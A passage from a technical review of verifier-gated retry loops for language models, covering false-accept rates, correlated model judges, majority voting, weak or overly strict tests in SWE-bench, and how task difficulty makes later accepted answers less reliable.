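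With t = 95% and f = 10%, two independent checks pass 90.25% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. The error rate among released answers falls from 2.6% to 0.28% for the strong model and from 29.6% to 4.2% for the weak model. The strong model's average number of attempts rises only slightly, from 1.28 to 1.38, but its checks per released answer rise from 1.28 to 2.76. If the two checks always agree, as when the same deterministic test suite is run twice, the second adds computation without changing the error rate.

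Many pairs of checks will fall between these extremes. Suppose 5% of wrong answers fool every check, and each of the others fools any one check just often enough to keep f at 10% overall. Right answers still pass each check independently. The strong model's errors per released answer would then be:

| Checks that must all accept | Checks independent | 5% of wrong answers fool every check | Checks always agree |
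|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

When the checks share a blind spot, the second check removes almost half of the errors and the third removes practically none. Further checks raise the error rate among accepted answers, because they keep rejecting right answers while the wrong answers in the blind spot pass every time.

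Zhao and colleagues also give a formula for checks that depend on each other. If a is the share of attempts that are right and pass all the checks, and b is the share that are wrong and pass them all, the error rate among released answers is b/(a + b). The formula still requires the attempts to be independent of one another. Because checks can depend on each other, measuring how often the whole set accepts wrong answers is safer than measuring one check's f and raising it to a power.

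Measurements show that model judges' errors are substantially correlated. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers. The average judge accepted 51% of them, and a third were accepted by at least six judges. If the judges had erred independently at the average rate, that share would have been about 15%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculates that n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The ten judges it studied had r = 0.206, making them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges even when all ten agree. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds about 2.2 effective votes and negligible benefit from using more than five judges.

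The error rate under unanimous checks depends on how many wrong answers fool every judge, and two panels with the same average correlation can differ greatly in that number. The figure 3.51 describes how much the average vote varies, so using it as m in the formula for unanimous checks would be a mistake.

### Letting the majority decide

A unanimity rule rejects more right answers with each added judge, so many designers use a majority vote. The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, gives a reason to expect this to work. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision.

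Iyengar drops the independence assumption by giving each answer its own probability of being accepted by a randomly chosen judge. With enough votes, a majority accepts nearly every answer that more than half the judges would accept and rejects nearly every answer that fewer than half would accept. Voting therefore increases the chance that a wrong answer passes if 75% of judges would accept it, from three in four with a single judge to almost certain with a large panel.

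Whether the error rate rises depends on what happens to right answers at the same time. If t₁ and f₁ are the acceptance rates with one judge and tₖ and fₖ the rates with a majority of k, voting raises errors per released answer exactly when

fₖ/f₁ > tₖ/t₁.

The f/t rule also applies to the panel as a whole. In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers fool three-quarters of the judges and the rest fool one in twenty judges, so f rises from 47% with one judge to 60% with a very large panel. If 90% of right answers convince every judge and 10% convince none, t stays at 90%. For a model with p = 40%, the error rate rises from 43.9% to 50%. But if every right answer convinces 60% of the judges, t rises from 60% to 100% and the error rate falls from 54.0% to 47.4%, even though the panel accepts more wrong answers than a single judge.

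Both outcomes are realistic. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | up 5.2% | down 25% |
| Acceptance of right answers | up 2.6% | up 7% |
| Effect on the error limit | higher on 61% of questions | lower on 86% of questions |
| Change in right answers submitted | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

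On MATH-500, nine calls made errors more likely on most questions, but the average error limit hardly changed. On GPQA, the average error limit fell from 43.1% to 36.2%, and the number of right answers rose most when the model made the most attempts.

Even on GPQA, nine judge calls per answer were too many for a fixed budget. Iyengar counted each judge call the same as generating an answer, so more checking meant fewer attempts. Always using nine calls returned 3.8 points fewer correct answers than the best plan chosen with hindsight, compared with 2.6 points fewer for always using one call. On MATH-500, the losses were 1.7 points with nine calls and 0.1 points with one.

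### Panels inside a retry loop

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a method called Repeated Checking with Regeneration. A model generates an answer, n separate calls to a checker vote on it, and the program releases it if at least k approve. Otherwise the model generates a new answer, with no cap on attempts. The checkers are copies of one model, so their votes differ only because the model samples its output at random.

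Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks where the model often failed. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a short algebra problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Its reply was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. In the other, GPT-3.5-turbo played a customer-service assistant that had to keep a password secret, and one attack extracted the password in 11 of 50 trials. They then ran the method with six checkers until they had 1,000 approved replies for each task.

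| | Algebra | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without checks, earlier sample | 62% | 22% |
| One checker accepts a bad reply | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| One checker accepts a good reply | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Predicted failures, independent votes | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted failures, each reply with its own approval rate | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured failures among approved replies | 15.6% | 3.2% |

The paper gives the approval threshold as four of six votes, but its formula and approval rates reproduce the predictions for independent votes only if three votes were enough. A threshold of four would give 3.7% and 0.4%, so the tests probably required three.

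On the algebra task, a single checker with the same approval rates would have left about 32% of released replies wrong, twice the rate measured with the panel. Using the panel cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked reply.

The fall from 22% to 3.2% in the password run overstates the panel's effect, because the model's unchecked failure rate there was 14.8%. The model generated 1,137 replies, of which 168 were bad. The panel rejected 136 of these and accepted 32, and it also rejected one good reply. It accepted 19% of the bad replies, about the same share as a single checker had accepted in the earlier sample. At those rates, one checker would also have given a failure rate of about 3.2%, for roughly a quarter of the cost. The single-checker figure comes from only 11 bad replies and could easily be off, but the run provides no evidence that six votes stopped more leaks than one.

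Differences in how often bad replies are approved also affect how low the error rate can go. Watts and Sokol estimate that if every bad reply has the same chance of approval, reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 50 times as much as an unchecked reply for the algebra task and 41 times for the password task. When they let each sampled reply have its own approval rate, the estimates rose to 109 and 160 times. They prove that the failure rate falls exponentially as cost increases, as long as the reply with the highest approval rate is good.

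With a large panel, the share of approving votes is a finely graded score, and errors can fall to zero only if some good replies score above every bad one. This is the same condition as the exception in Dorner and colleagues' limit. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee it when the number of possible replies is enormous. Their algebra sample contained 62 bad replies, so a kind of mistake that makes up 5% of bad replies would have about a 4% chance of not appearing in it. If that mistake convinced every checker, no panel of them, however large, could bring the failure rate below about 7.5%.

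## How often real verifiers accept wrong answers

A verifier's false-accept rate f depends on both the quality of the check and the kinds of mistakes the model makes. A spelling checker would have an f near zero for a writer whose only mistakes are misspellings, but an f of 100% for one who spells perfectly and gets dates wrong. Any measured f therefore applies only to the verifier, model and definition of a right answer used to measure it.

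### Format checks

A format or schema check tests whether an answer has the required structure, such as valid JSON (a standard data format) with a date in the date field and a number in the price field. It doesn't test whether the date or the price is right, so its f is the share of wrong answers that are well formed.

In the Chicago crime assistant, that share depended heavily on the prompt. With the one-sentence prompt, the validator rejected roughly 29 of 88 first queries per run, and about five of the queries that passed gave a wrong result. If those five are typical of first attempts, the validator accepted about 5 of 34 wrong queries, so f was about 15%. With detailed instructions, the validator rejected only about one query and still passed about five wrong ones, so f was about 83%. The same validator let through about as many errors as before, but f rose because the better prompt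 had removed most of the mistakes it could catch.

Format checks also reject right answers. V and colleagues point out that a rule may not recognise "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer. Someone can add a rule for units, but writing rules for every such case takes too long.

### Test suites

A test suite leaves unchecked the inputs that nobody chose and the requirements that nobody wrote a test for.

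Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a coding system must fix a real issue in an open-source Python project. The system's patch (its change to the code) is judged by tests that the system never sees. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to change how Django, a web framework, sends a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

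To find more gaps like this, Yu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests for the code around each fix. The model also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then new tests to catch them. The researchers retested 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from 30 leading systems, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. In a sample of 100 patches that failed, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

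Other second checks give very different figures. UTBoost, an earlier project that also added model-written tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recounts the results of PatchDiff, which ran all the available developer tests on 877 accepted patches. Of these, 68 failed. PatchDiff also compared each patch's behaviour with that of the official fix and found suspicious differences in 260. Researchers inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51.

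METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. The tests had passed 265 of the AI-written patches, and METR estimates that the maintainers would refuse about half of those. The estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, as they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had merged.

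| Second check on accepted patches | Patches | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| All developer tests (PatchDiff) | 877 | 7.8% |
| Stronger tests (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Maintainers' review (METR) | 265 | about half, after adjustment |

The first three rows are closer to a measure of wrong answers than the last. Maintainers rejected some patches only for their style, so METR's figure measures how often patches fall short of a project's standards, which are stricter than whether the code works. UTBoost's figure is low mostly because it strengthened so few weak tests. It found accepted patches to reject on 10 tasks, while Yu and colleagues found them on 251.

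### Tests that reject right answers

Tests can also require details the user never asked for. One Django task is to fix an issue in which an enormous date crashes a form. The test passes only if the code returns exactly "0-0-0", a value that doesn't appear in the issue. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) use this case in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* to show how a reasonable fix can fail.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject working solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the tasks OpenAI did not audit may include more.

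OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The faults included overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements, and tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

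These percentages count tasks, so they don't give t, the share of right answers that the tests accept. A strict test still accepts a right answer that happens to match the detail it requires. Aggarwal and Hu come closer to counting answers. They had two language models read the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and flagged the 117 tasks where both models thought a reasonable fix could fail. Another model run then loosened the tests, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks now passed.

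Some of those patches may be wrong, because looser tests also let more errors through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests on unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed too. METR's maintainers found fewer unfair rejections. They reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue.

Stronger tests can bring back the same problem. Yu and colleagues found that the tests they added depended on details of the official fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and they corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections.

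### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Researchers use "false positive rate" for two different quantities. Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. METR uses it when discussing what share of accepted patches the maintainers would merge. The 19.8% from Yu and colleagues is also a share of accepted patches. If d is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

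f = d × s/(1 − p).

Thirty systems attempting 500 tasks make 15,000 attempts, of which the original tests accepted 11,041 and rejected 3,959. Suppose the stronger tests are right about every accepted patch and all the rejected attempts were wrong. Then 6,143 attempts were wrong and the original tests accepted 2,184 of them, so f is 36% and t is 100%. If instead 61% of the patches that Aggarwal and Hu re-ran were right, about 1,330 of the rejections were mistaken, which would lower t to 87% and raise f to 45%. This range is rough because the two teams may not have used the same 30 systems.

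The measured 19.8% is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, so using it as f in the retry formula would be a mistake. With p = 59%, the success rate under the stronger tests, and t = 100%, the formula would then predict that only 12% of accepted patches are wrong.

But f can also be smaller than d. For the weakest model that FormaFin checked, d was 1% even though most of the model's answers were wrong, so f was at most about 0.3%. In general, f is smaller than d if the verifier accepts fewer answers than the model gets wrong, and larger if it accepts more.

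Yu and colleagues report a "false-negative rate" of 10.6%, which is the number of tasks with overly strict new tests (53) divided by 500. This rate does not directly measure how many correct patches those tests would reject.

### Model judges

A language model acting as a judge reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is right. It can consider anything a human reader could, including requirements that can't be written as tests. But without tools, it can't run code or look anything up, so it misses any error that it overlooks or that its training doesn't let it recognize.

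In the MATH-500 data that Iyengar analysed, eight judges accepted on average 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which produced 100 for each of the 500 problems and got about 22% of them wrong. If a judge with these average rates had checked each answer once, about 13% of the accepted answers would have been wrong. The check would therefore roughly halve the odds of an error, whereas in the invented example with f = 10% it reduces them by a factor of 9.5.

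A judge can also score software patches without running them. On SWE-Bench Verified, one such judge scored a right patch above a wrong one for the same issue about 75% of the time. The figure rises to 79% for patches from different issues, because the judge tends to give higher scores on issues that the model usually solves. In a retry loop, the judge has to tell right answers from wrong ones on a single request, so the 75% figure matters more.

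The following rates come from different tasks and shouldn't serve as a ranking of verifiers.

| Verifier and task | Answers | Standard of truth | f | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format validator, Chicago queries, short prompt | about 88 per run | Match with a reference result | about 15% | 100% |
| Same validator, detailed prompt | about 88 per run | Match with a reference result | about 83% | 100% |
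| Original tests, SWE-bench Verified | about 15,000 | Stronger and loosened tests | 36% to 45% | 100% to 87% |
| Model judges, MATH-500 (Iyengar) | 50,000 | Reference answers | 50.7% | 93.1% |
| One checker, algebra (Watts and Sokol) | 100 | Whether the reply kept to the right solution | 20.6% | 72.9% |
| One checker, password (Watts and Sokol) | 50 | Whether the reply leaked the password | 18.4% | 95.3% |

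The algebra checker accepted far fewer wrong answers than the MATH-500 judges did, but it rejected more than a quarter of the right ones. Its f/t is 0.28, compared with 0.54 for the judges. The validator's t is 100% because it rejects only queries that the database can't run, and those can't return the right result.

### Checks against source documents

Some systems answer questions from a set of documents, and the verifier checks whether the documents support the answer. It may search for an exact quotation or use a model to judge whether a passage implies a claim. A verifier that uses a model also makes the mistakes that model judges make.

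Even a perfect comparison with the documents doesn't check whether the documents are correct. Suppose a shop has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, but the old policy is still in the files. That policy fully supports the wrong answer, "30 days". If 30% of a model's wrong answers repeat an outdated or mistaken document, f can't fall below 30%, however carefully the verifier compares the text. An answer can also match its source but omit an exception in the next paragraph, or rely on a policy for a different product.

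This gives only a lower bound on f. The actual value depends on how often the files are wrong and how often the model misquotes them. A team can estimate both from a sample of its own wrong answers.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the checker has no bugs, it never accepts an invalid proof, so f is zero for the formal statement. But users usually ask in ordinary language, so a person or program has to translate the question into a formal statement. If the translation omits a condition or gets a definition slightly wrong, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Some of the worst mistranslations are also the easiest to prove, because any statement follows from contradictory assumptions.

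Suppose a system translates each question into a statement once, then tries to prove that statement until the checker accepts a proof. If it mistranslates 5% of questions and half of those faulty statements are provable, then with enough attempts it will return 2.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. If it also proves every correctly translated statement, 2.6% of the answers it returns are wrong, even with a perfect checker. More attempts can't reduce this rate, because any proof of a mistranslated statement answers the wrong question.

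V and colleagues describe several verifiers that turn ordinary reasoning into logic or a program before checking it. One of them, RaLU, trains a separate verifier to check whether the program matches the original wording. This addresses the weak point, which is the translation, but the separate verifier's own f isn't zero, so the guarantee covers only the steps after the translation.

### Why a stronger model can have a higher f

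HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to each. Iyengar used the original tests as the verifier and the larger suite to determine which answers were correct. The value of f ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 models by f gave almost the same order as ranking them by success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical order.

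The same pattern appeared on MBPP+, another extended benchmark, where the correlation was 0.95 across ten models. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs from three models on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and again found that stronger models had a higher f. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most of these problems but accepted many on a few. Stroebl and colleagues had already reported the link for HumanEval and MBPP.

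The explanation is probably the same as for the Chicago validator. A weak model's programs often crash or fail on the first ordinary input, so almost any test catches them. A strong model makes few mistakes of that sort, so a larger share of its mistakes are in rare cases that the tests don't cover. Strong models also produce few wrong programs, so their measured f is based on fewer problems and is less certain.

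A higher f doesn't necessarily mean more errors. We can combine Iyengar's values of f with hypothetical success rates of 10% for the weak model and 90% for the strong one. A program that passes the larger suite also passes the original tests within it, so t is 100%.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (illustrative) | 10% | 90% |
| f (measured by Iyengar) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong answers per 100 requests, one attempt | 1.4 | 3.1 |
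| Wrong answers per 100 requests, up to three attempts | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Right answers per 100 requests, up to three attempts | 26.7 | 96.6 |
| Errors per released answer | 11.9% | 3.3% |

With one attempt, the weak model releases fewer wrong answers than the strong model, because the tests reject nearly everything it writes. But the answers it does release are more than three times as likely to be wrong. With equal t, the strong model's released answers are more reliable if f grows by a smaller factor than the odds of success, p/(1 − p). Here f is about 21 times higher for the strong model, and the odds are 81 times higher. If the strong model's success rate were below about 70%, its released answers would be wrong more often than the weak model's.

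A team that upgrades its model but keeps the old value of f can badly underestimate its error rate. Using 1.5% for the strong model would predict an error rate of 0.17% among released answers, about one-twentieth of the 3.3% in the table. Iyengar recommends measuring the verifier again whenever the model changes.

Adjusting the threshold may be enough for a verifier that gives scores, but pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, to compare wrong MATH-500 answers from two Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19. The reward models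 had been giving higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, right and wrong.

### When a model checks its own work

When the same model generates and verifies an answer, its mistakes in the two roles may have the same cause. It may notice a multiplication error when it rereads the answer, but if it misunderstood the question, it will probably misunderstand it again and approve the wrong answer.

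In an invented example, a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, of which 12 are slips and 8 are misreadings of the question. When it checks its own work, it accepts 95% of the right answers, 10% of the slips and 90% of the misreadings. It accepts 8.4 of the 20 wrong answers, so f is 42% and about 10% of accepted answers are wrong. A second model has the same acceptance rates but shares only 2 of the 8 misreadings, and it catches the other 6 as often as it catches slips. It accepts 3.6 wrong answers, so f is 18% and 4.5% of accepted answers are wrong. The improvement comes entirely from the 6 misreadings it doesn't share. A closely related model from another company would be no better than a self-check if it misread the same questions.

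Wu and colleagues point out that when a coding system writes its own tests for an issue and uses them to choose a patch, the tests can carry the same misunderstanding as the patch. They report an experiment on 449 tasks in which language models wrote both the patches and the tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the model-written tests failed the benchmark's hidden tests (22%). With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 did (33%). These are shares of accepted patches, not values of f. The experiment didn't compare these tests with tests from an unrelated source, so it doesn't show how many of the errors came from a shared misreading and how many from weak tests.

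Other results suggest that weak tests are common. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how often a set of tests rejects wrong patches and how often it accepts right ones. Wu and colleagues report that the best main configuration reproduced the original bug on 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every right patch in the sample and rejected every wrong one on only 9% of tasks. This standard is demanding, since one misjudged patch fails the task, and the labels marking patches as right or wrong come from the benchmarks' own imperfect tests.

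To isolate the effect of self-checking, one would have the model that wrote the answers and an unrelated model judge the same answers, then compare f at thresholds where both accept the same share of right answers. Without that adjustment, a merely lenient judge would seem to share the answering model's blind spots. The same problem made the reward models seem worse at catching the larger Llama model's errors.

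A model that misreads a request can write a test that rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones. If the user asked for sales by week but the model writes a test for sales by month, the test will reject the weekly report and accept the monthly one. For that request f is higher than t, even if the verifier is good on average. A retry that happened to produce the right report would fail, and the loop would continue until it produced a wrong one.

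## Why later acceptances are less reliable when tasks differ in difficulty

Real tasks differ in difficulty. The model soon gets the easy ones right and the verifier accepts those answers, so later attempts go mostly to tasks that the model usually gets wrong. An answer accepted on the fifth attempt is therefore more likely to be wrong than one accepted on the first. Zhao and colleagues proved that earlier rejections do not change the probability that an accepted answer is right if all tasks are identical. When difficulty varies, earlier rejections are evidence that the accepted answer is wrong, even if the model and the verifier work the same way on every attempt.

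Tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a sample of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would include at least one right answer for 96% of them. Using the success rates measured for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

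### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Suppose 80% of tasks are easy for a model (p = 95%) and 20% are hard (p = 5%). On both kinds of task, the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Unchecked attempts would be wrong on 23% of requests, with easy tasks contributing 4 percentage points and hard tasks 19.

We can apply the formula for equal chances to the easy and hard tasks separately and add the results. The verifier rejects about 9% of attempts at easy tasks and 86% of attempts at hard ones. Out of 100 requests, about 7 easy tasks and 17 hard ones remain in the loop after one round, and fewer than one easy task and about 15 hard ones remain after two.

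| Attempt | Hard share of tasks still in the loop | Right answers added, per 100 requests | Wrong answers added, per 100 requests | Wrong share of answers accepted on this attempt | Right answers added per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 73.2 | 2.3 | 3% | 31.8 |
| 2 | 70% | 7.5 | 1.7 | 18% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 52% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 65% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 66% | 0.51 |

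By the third attempt, an accepted answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. By the fifth, almost all the remaining tasks are hard, and two-thirds of accepted answers are wrong.

| Policy | Right, per 100 requests | Wrong, per 100 requests | Unresolved, per 100 requests | Errors per released answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 77.0 | 23.0 | 0 | 23.0% |
| K = 1 | 73.2 | 2.3 | 24.6 | 3.0% |
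| K = 2 | 80.6 | 4.0 | 15.4 | 4.7% |
| K = 5 | 83.1 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 8.4% |
| K = 10 | 84.8 | 10.9 | 4.3 | 11.4% |
| No cap | 86.2 | 13.8 | 0 | 13.8% |

A single check removes nine-tenths of the errors, but unlimited retries bring back more than half of them. The second attempt is worthwhile, adding 7.5 right answers and 1.7 wrong ones. All later attempts together add 5.6 right answers and 9.8 wrong ones. Whatever the cap on attempts, the loop still releases fewer errors than an unchecked attempt, because f is below t on every task.

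The formula for identical tasks, applied to the average success rate of 77%, gives an error rate of 3.0% among released answers at every cap, with about 0.1% of requests unresolved after five attempts. The true error rate at five attempts is 8.4%, and 9.3% of requests remain unresolved. A trial with a single attempt per request wouldn't show the mistake, because the calculations for identical and varied tasks agree exactly when K = 1.

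### Why the wrong share rises

Divide the tasks into groups, and let w be a group's share of all tasks. The wrong share of the answers accepted on attempt j is

(sum of w(1 − s)^(j − 1) × f(1 − p)) / (sum of w(1 − s)^(j − 1) × s),

where both sums run over the groups. Each further attempt multiplies a group's weight by 1 − s, so weight moves towards the groups whose answers the verifier rejects most often. If t and f are the same for every task, and f is above zero but below t, those are the groups with the lowest p. They are also the groups whose accepted answers are most often wrong. The wrong share therefore rises with every attempt and approaches that of the hardest group, which is 66.7% in the example. If the model can't solve some of the tasks at all, it approaches 100%.

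*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a continuous spread of difficulty. It assumes that the verifier accepts every right answer, that f is the same for every task, and that all values of p are equally likely at the start. The expected wrong share then rises strictly with the number of attempts needed for the first acceptance.

The researchers also tested this on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a verifier compared the final answers with a reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took before the verifier had accepted at least one solution and rejected at least one. Three mathematicians with PhDs reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. The mathematicians judged 28% of the solutions wrong in the group that took two attempts,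 35% in the group that took three or four, and 49% in the group that took five to eight.

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be chance, though the difference between 28% and 35% could be. The percentages themselves are harder to interpret, partly because the first group leaves out the easiest problems, those where the verifier accepted both of the first two solutions. Also, the verifier had already compared final answers, so many of the errors were probably faulty reasoning behind a matching answer, which wouldn't matter to someone who only needed the answer. Two model judges found a similar rise at lower levels, from 12% to 24% and from 7% to 13%.

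A small coding experiment gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, 17 of the 54 first answers that the check accepted from one model, Ornith, failed the final tests, as did 9 of 49 from another, Gemma. When answers accepted on retries are included, the failures rise to 25 of 69 for Ornith and 11 of 62 for Gemma. So 8 of the 15 answers accepted on retries failed for Ornith, but only 2 of 13 for Gemma. These samples are too small to settle the question, and in some of the retries the model was shown its earlier failure, which may have changed its success rate.

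### When the false-accept rate also varies

The verifier will accept wrong answers more often on some tasks than on others. The next table keeps f at 10% on the easy tasks of the 80/20 mixture and varies it on the hard ones.

| f on hard tasks | Errors per request, K = 1 | K = 5 | No cap | Wrong share, accepted on first attempt | Wrong share, accepted on fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 17% |
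| 10% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 3% | 66% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 15.3% | 17.6% | 8% | 85% |

The hard tasks make up a fifth of the requests, but after a few attempts they account for almost all the new errors. A team that wants to predict how retries will affect its error rate therefore needs to know f on the tasks the model usually fails. That value may be far from the average f over all tasks.

If f varies between tasks, later acceptances can be more reliable than earlier ones. Suppose p is 50% and t is 95% on every task, but the tests reject every wrong answer on half the tasks and accept 40% of them on the other half. Tasks with weak tests then tend to leave the loop sooner, because more of their wrong answers are accepted. Of the answers accepted on the first attempt, 17% are wrong, compared with 5% on the fifth. Later acceptances are less reliable only if the tasks that stay in the loop longer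 are those whose accepted answers are more often wrong.

Real verifiers do vary with task difficulty. The patch judge that Iyengar studied on SWE-Bench Verified scores easy issues higher, which would reduce the rise in the wrong share. On GPQA, the judges' t and f both varied with difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65. For the software patches, forecasts of the measured success rates were off by 5.4 percentage points when the model used one average t and f for all issues, compared with 2.7 when it let the rates vary by issue.

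### Choosing the retry cap

Let B be the benefit of a right answer, C the cost of an error and c the cost of an attempt, and count an unresolved request as zero. On a task with success rate p, another attempt is worth

Btp − Cf(1 − p) − c.

The p for a particular task is unknown, but the program can average this value over the tasks likely to still be in the loop. Each group's weight is w(1 − s)^(j − 1) divided by the sum of this expression over all groups. The best cap is the last attempt for which the average is positive.

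If all tasks are identical, the average value of another attempt never changes, so only an outside limit, such as a deadline, can justify stopping partway. If tasks differ in difficulty while t and f stay constant, each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. This lowers the value of trying again, so once that value turns negative, it stays negative.

The last column of the first table can be used to find the best cap on attempts for the 80/20 mixture when attempts cost nothing. An attempt is worth making if the harm from an error, measured in right answers, is less than the number of right answers the attempt adds per wrong one. If the harm equals the value of one or four right answers, the best cap is two attempts. If it equals the value of eight, the best cap is one. Above 32, the program shouldn't release the model's answers at all. Below 0.5, even attempts at hard tasks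 are worthwhile, so no cap is needed.

If each error cancels out four right answers, a cap of two attempts yields a net 64.8 right answers per 100 requests. A cap of one yields 64.0, so the choice between them hardly matters. The net falls to 52.8 with five attempts and 31.1 with unlimited attempts. Releasing unchecked answers would do net harm, at −15.

When the decision to retry is this close, the cost of another attempt can settle it. Among the requests that reach a second attempt, about 31% get a right answer from it and 7% a wrong one. With wrong answers weighted as before, the second attempt's expected net value is only 3.4% of the value of a right answer. If the attempt costs more than that, the loop should stop after the first and leave the request unresolved or pass it to a reviewer. A sound verifier accepts no wrong answers, so only the cost of attempts or a deadline can justify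 limiting their number.

### The 2024 experiment

Stroebl and colleagues published the first study of this effect in November 2024. They generated 200 programs for each HumanEval task with four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and HumanEval+ to determine whether programs were correct.

For every cap on attempts up to 200, the study scored a right answer as 1, an unresolved task as 0, and an accepted error as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. It repeated the calculation 1,000 times, shuffling the order of the same programs each time, and averaged the scores. When an accepted error lost four times as many points as a right answer gained, the best cap was at most five attempts for all four models, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty for errors was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

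The share of errors among accepted programs rose with the number of attempts, even though each program was an independent sample. The researchers traced this to differences in task difficulty, as the model nearly always solved one cluster of tasks and rarely solved another.

They also built a two-group model of the kind used above. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks were easy, with an average success rate of 87%, and 42% were hard, with an average of 13%. The tests accepted every right program and 25% of wrong ones. With these values, 16% of programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% of those accepted on the second and 58% on the third. The best limit is three attempts if a wrong answer cancels out the value of 0.7 right answers, two if it cancels out one, and one if it cancels out two.

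A cap of five attempts isn't a general rule. Errors rose sharply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, whose best caps were much higher when the penalty for an error was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also had no evidence of how large that penalty is in practice, and they studied only programming tasks checked by human-written tests. The 1,000 reorderings remove the effect of which program happened to come first, but the results still cover only HumanEval's 164 tasks.

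### Knowing which tasks are hard

A single cap applies to both easy and hard tasks. In the 80/20 mixture, a program that could distinguish them would retry the easy ones without limit and decline the hard ones. Counting each error as a loss of four right answers, that policy yields a net 77.8 right answers per 100 requests, compared with 64.8 for the best single cap.

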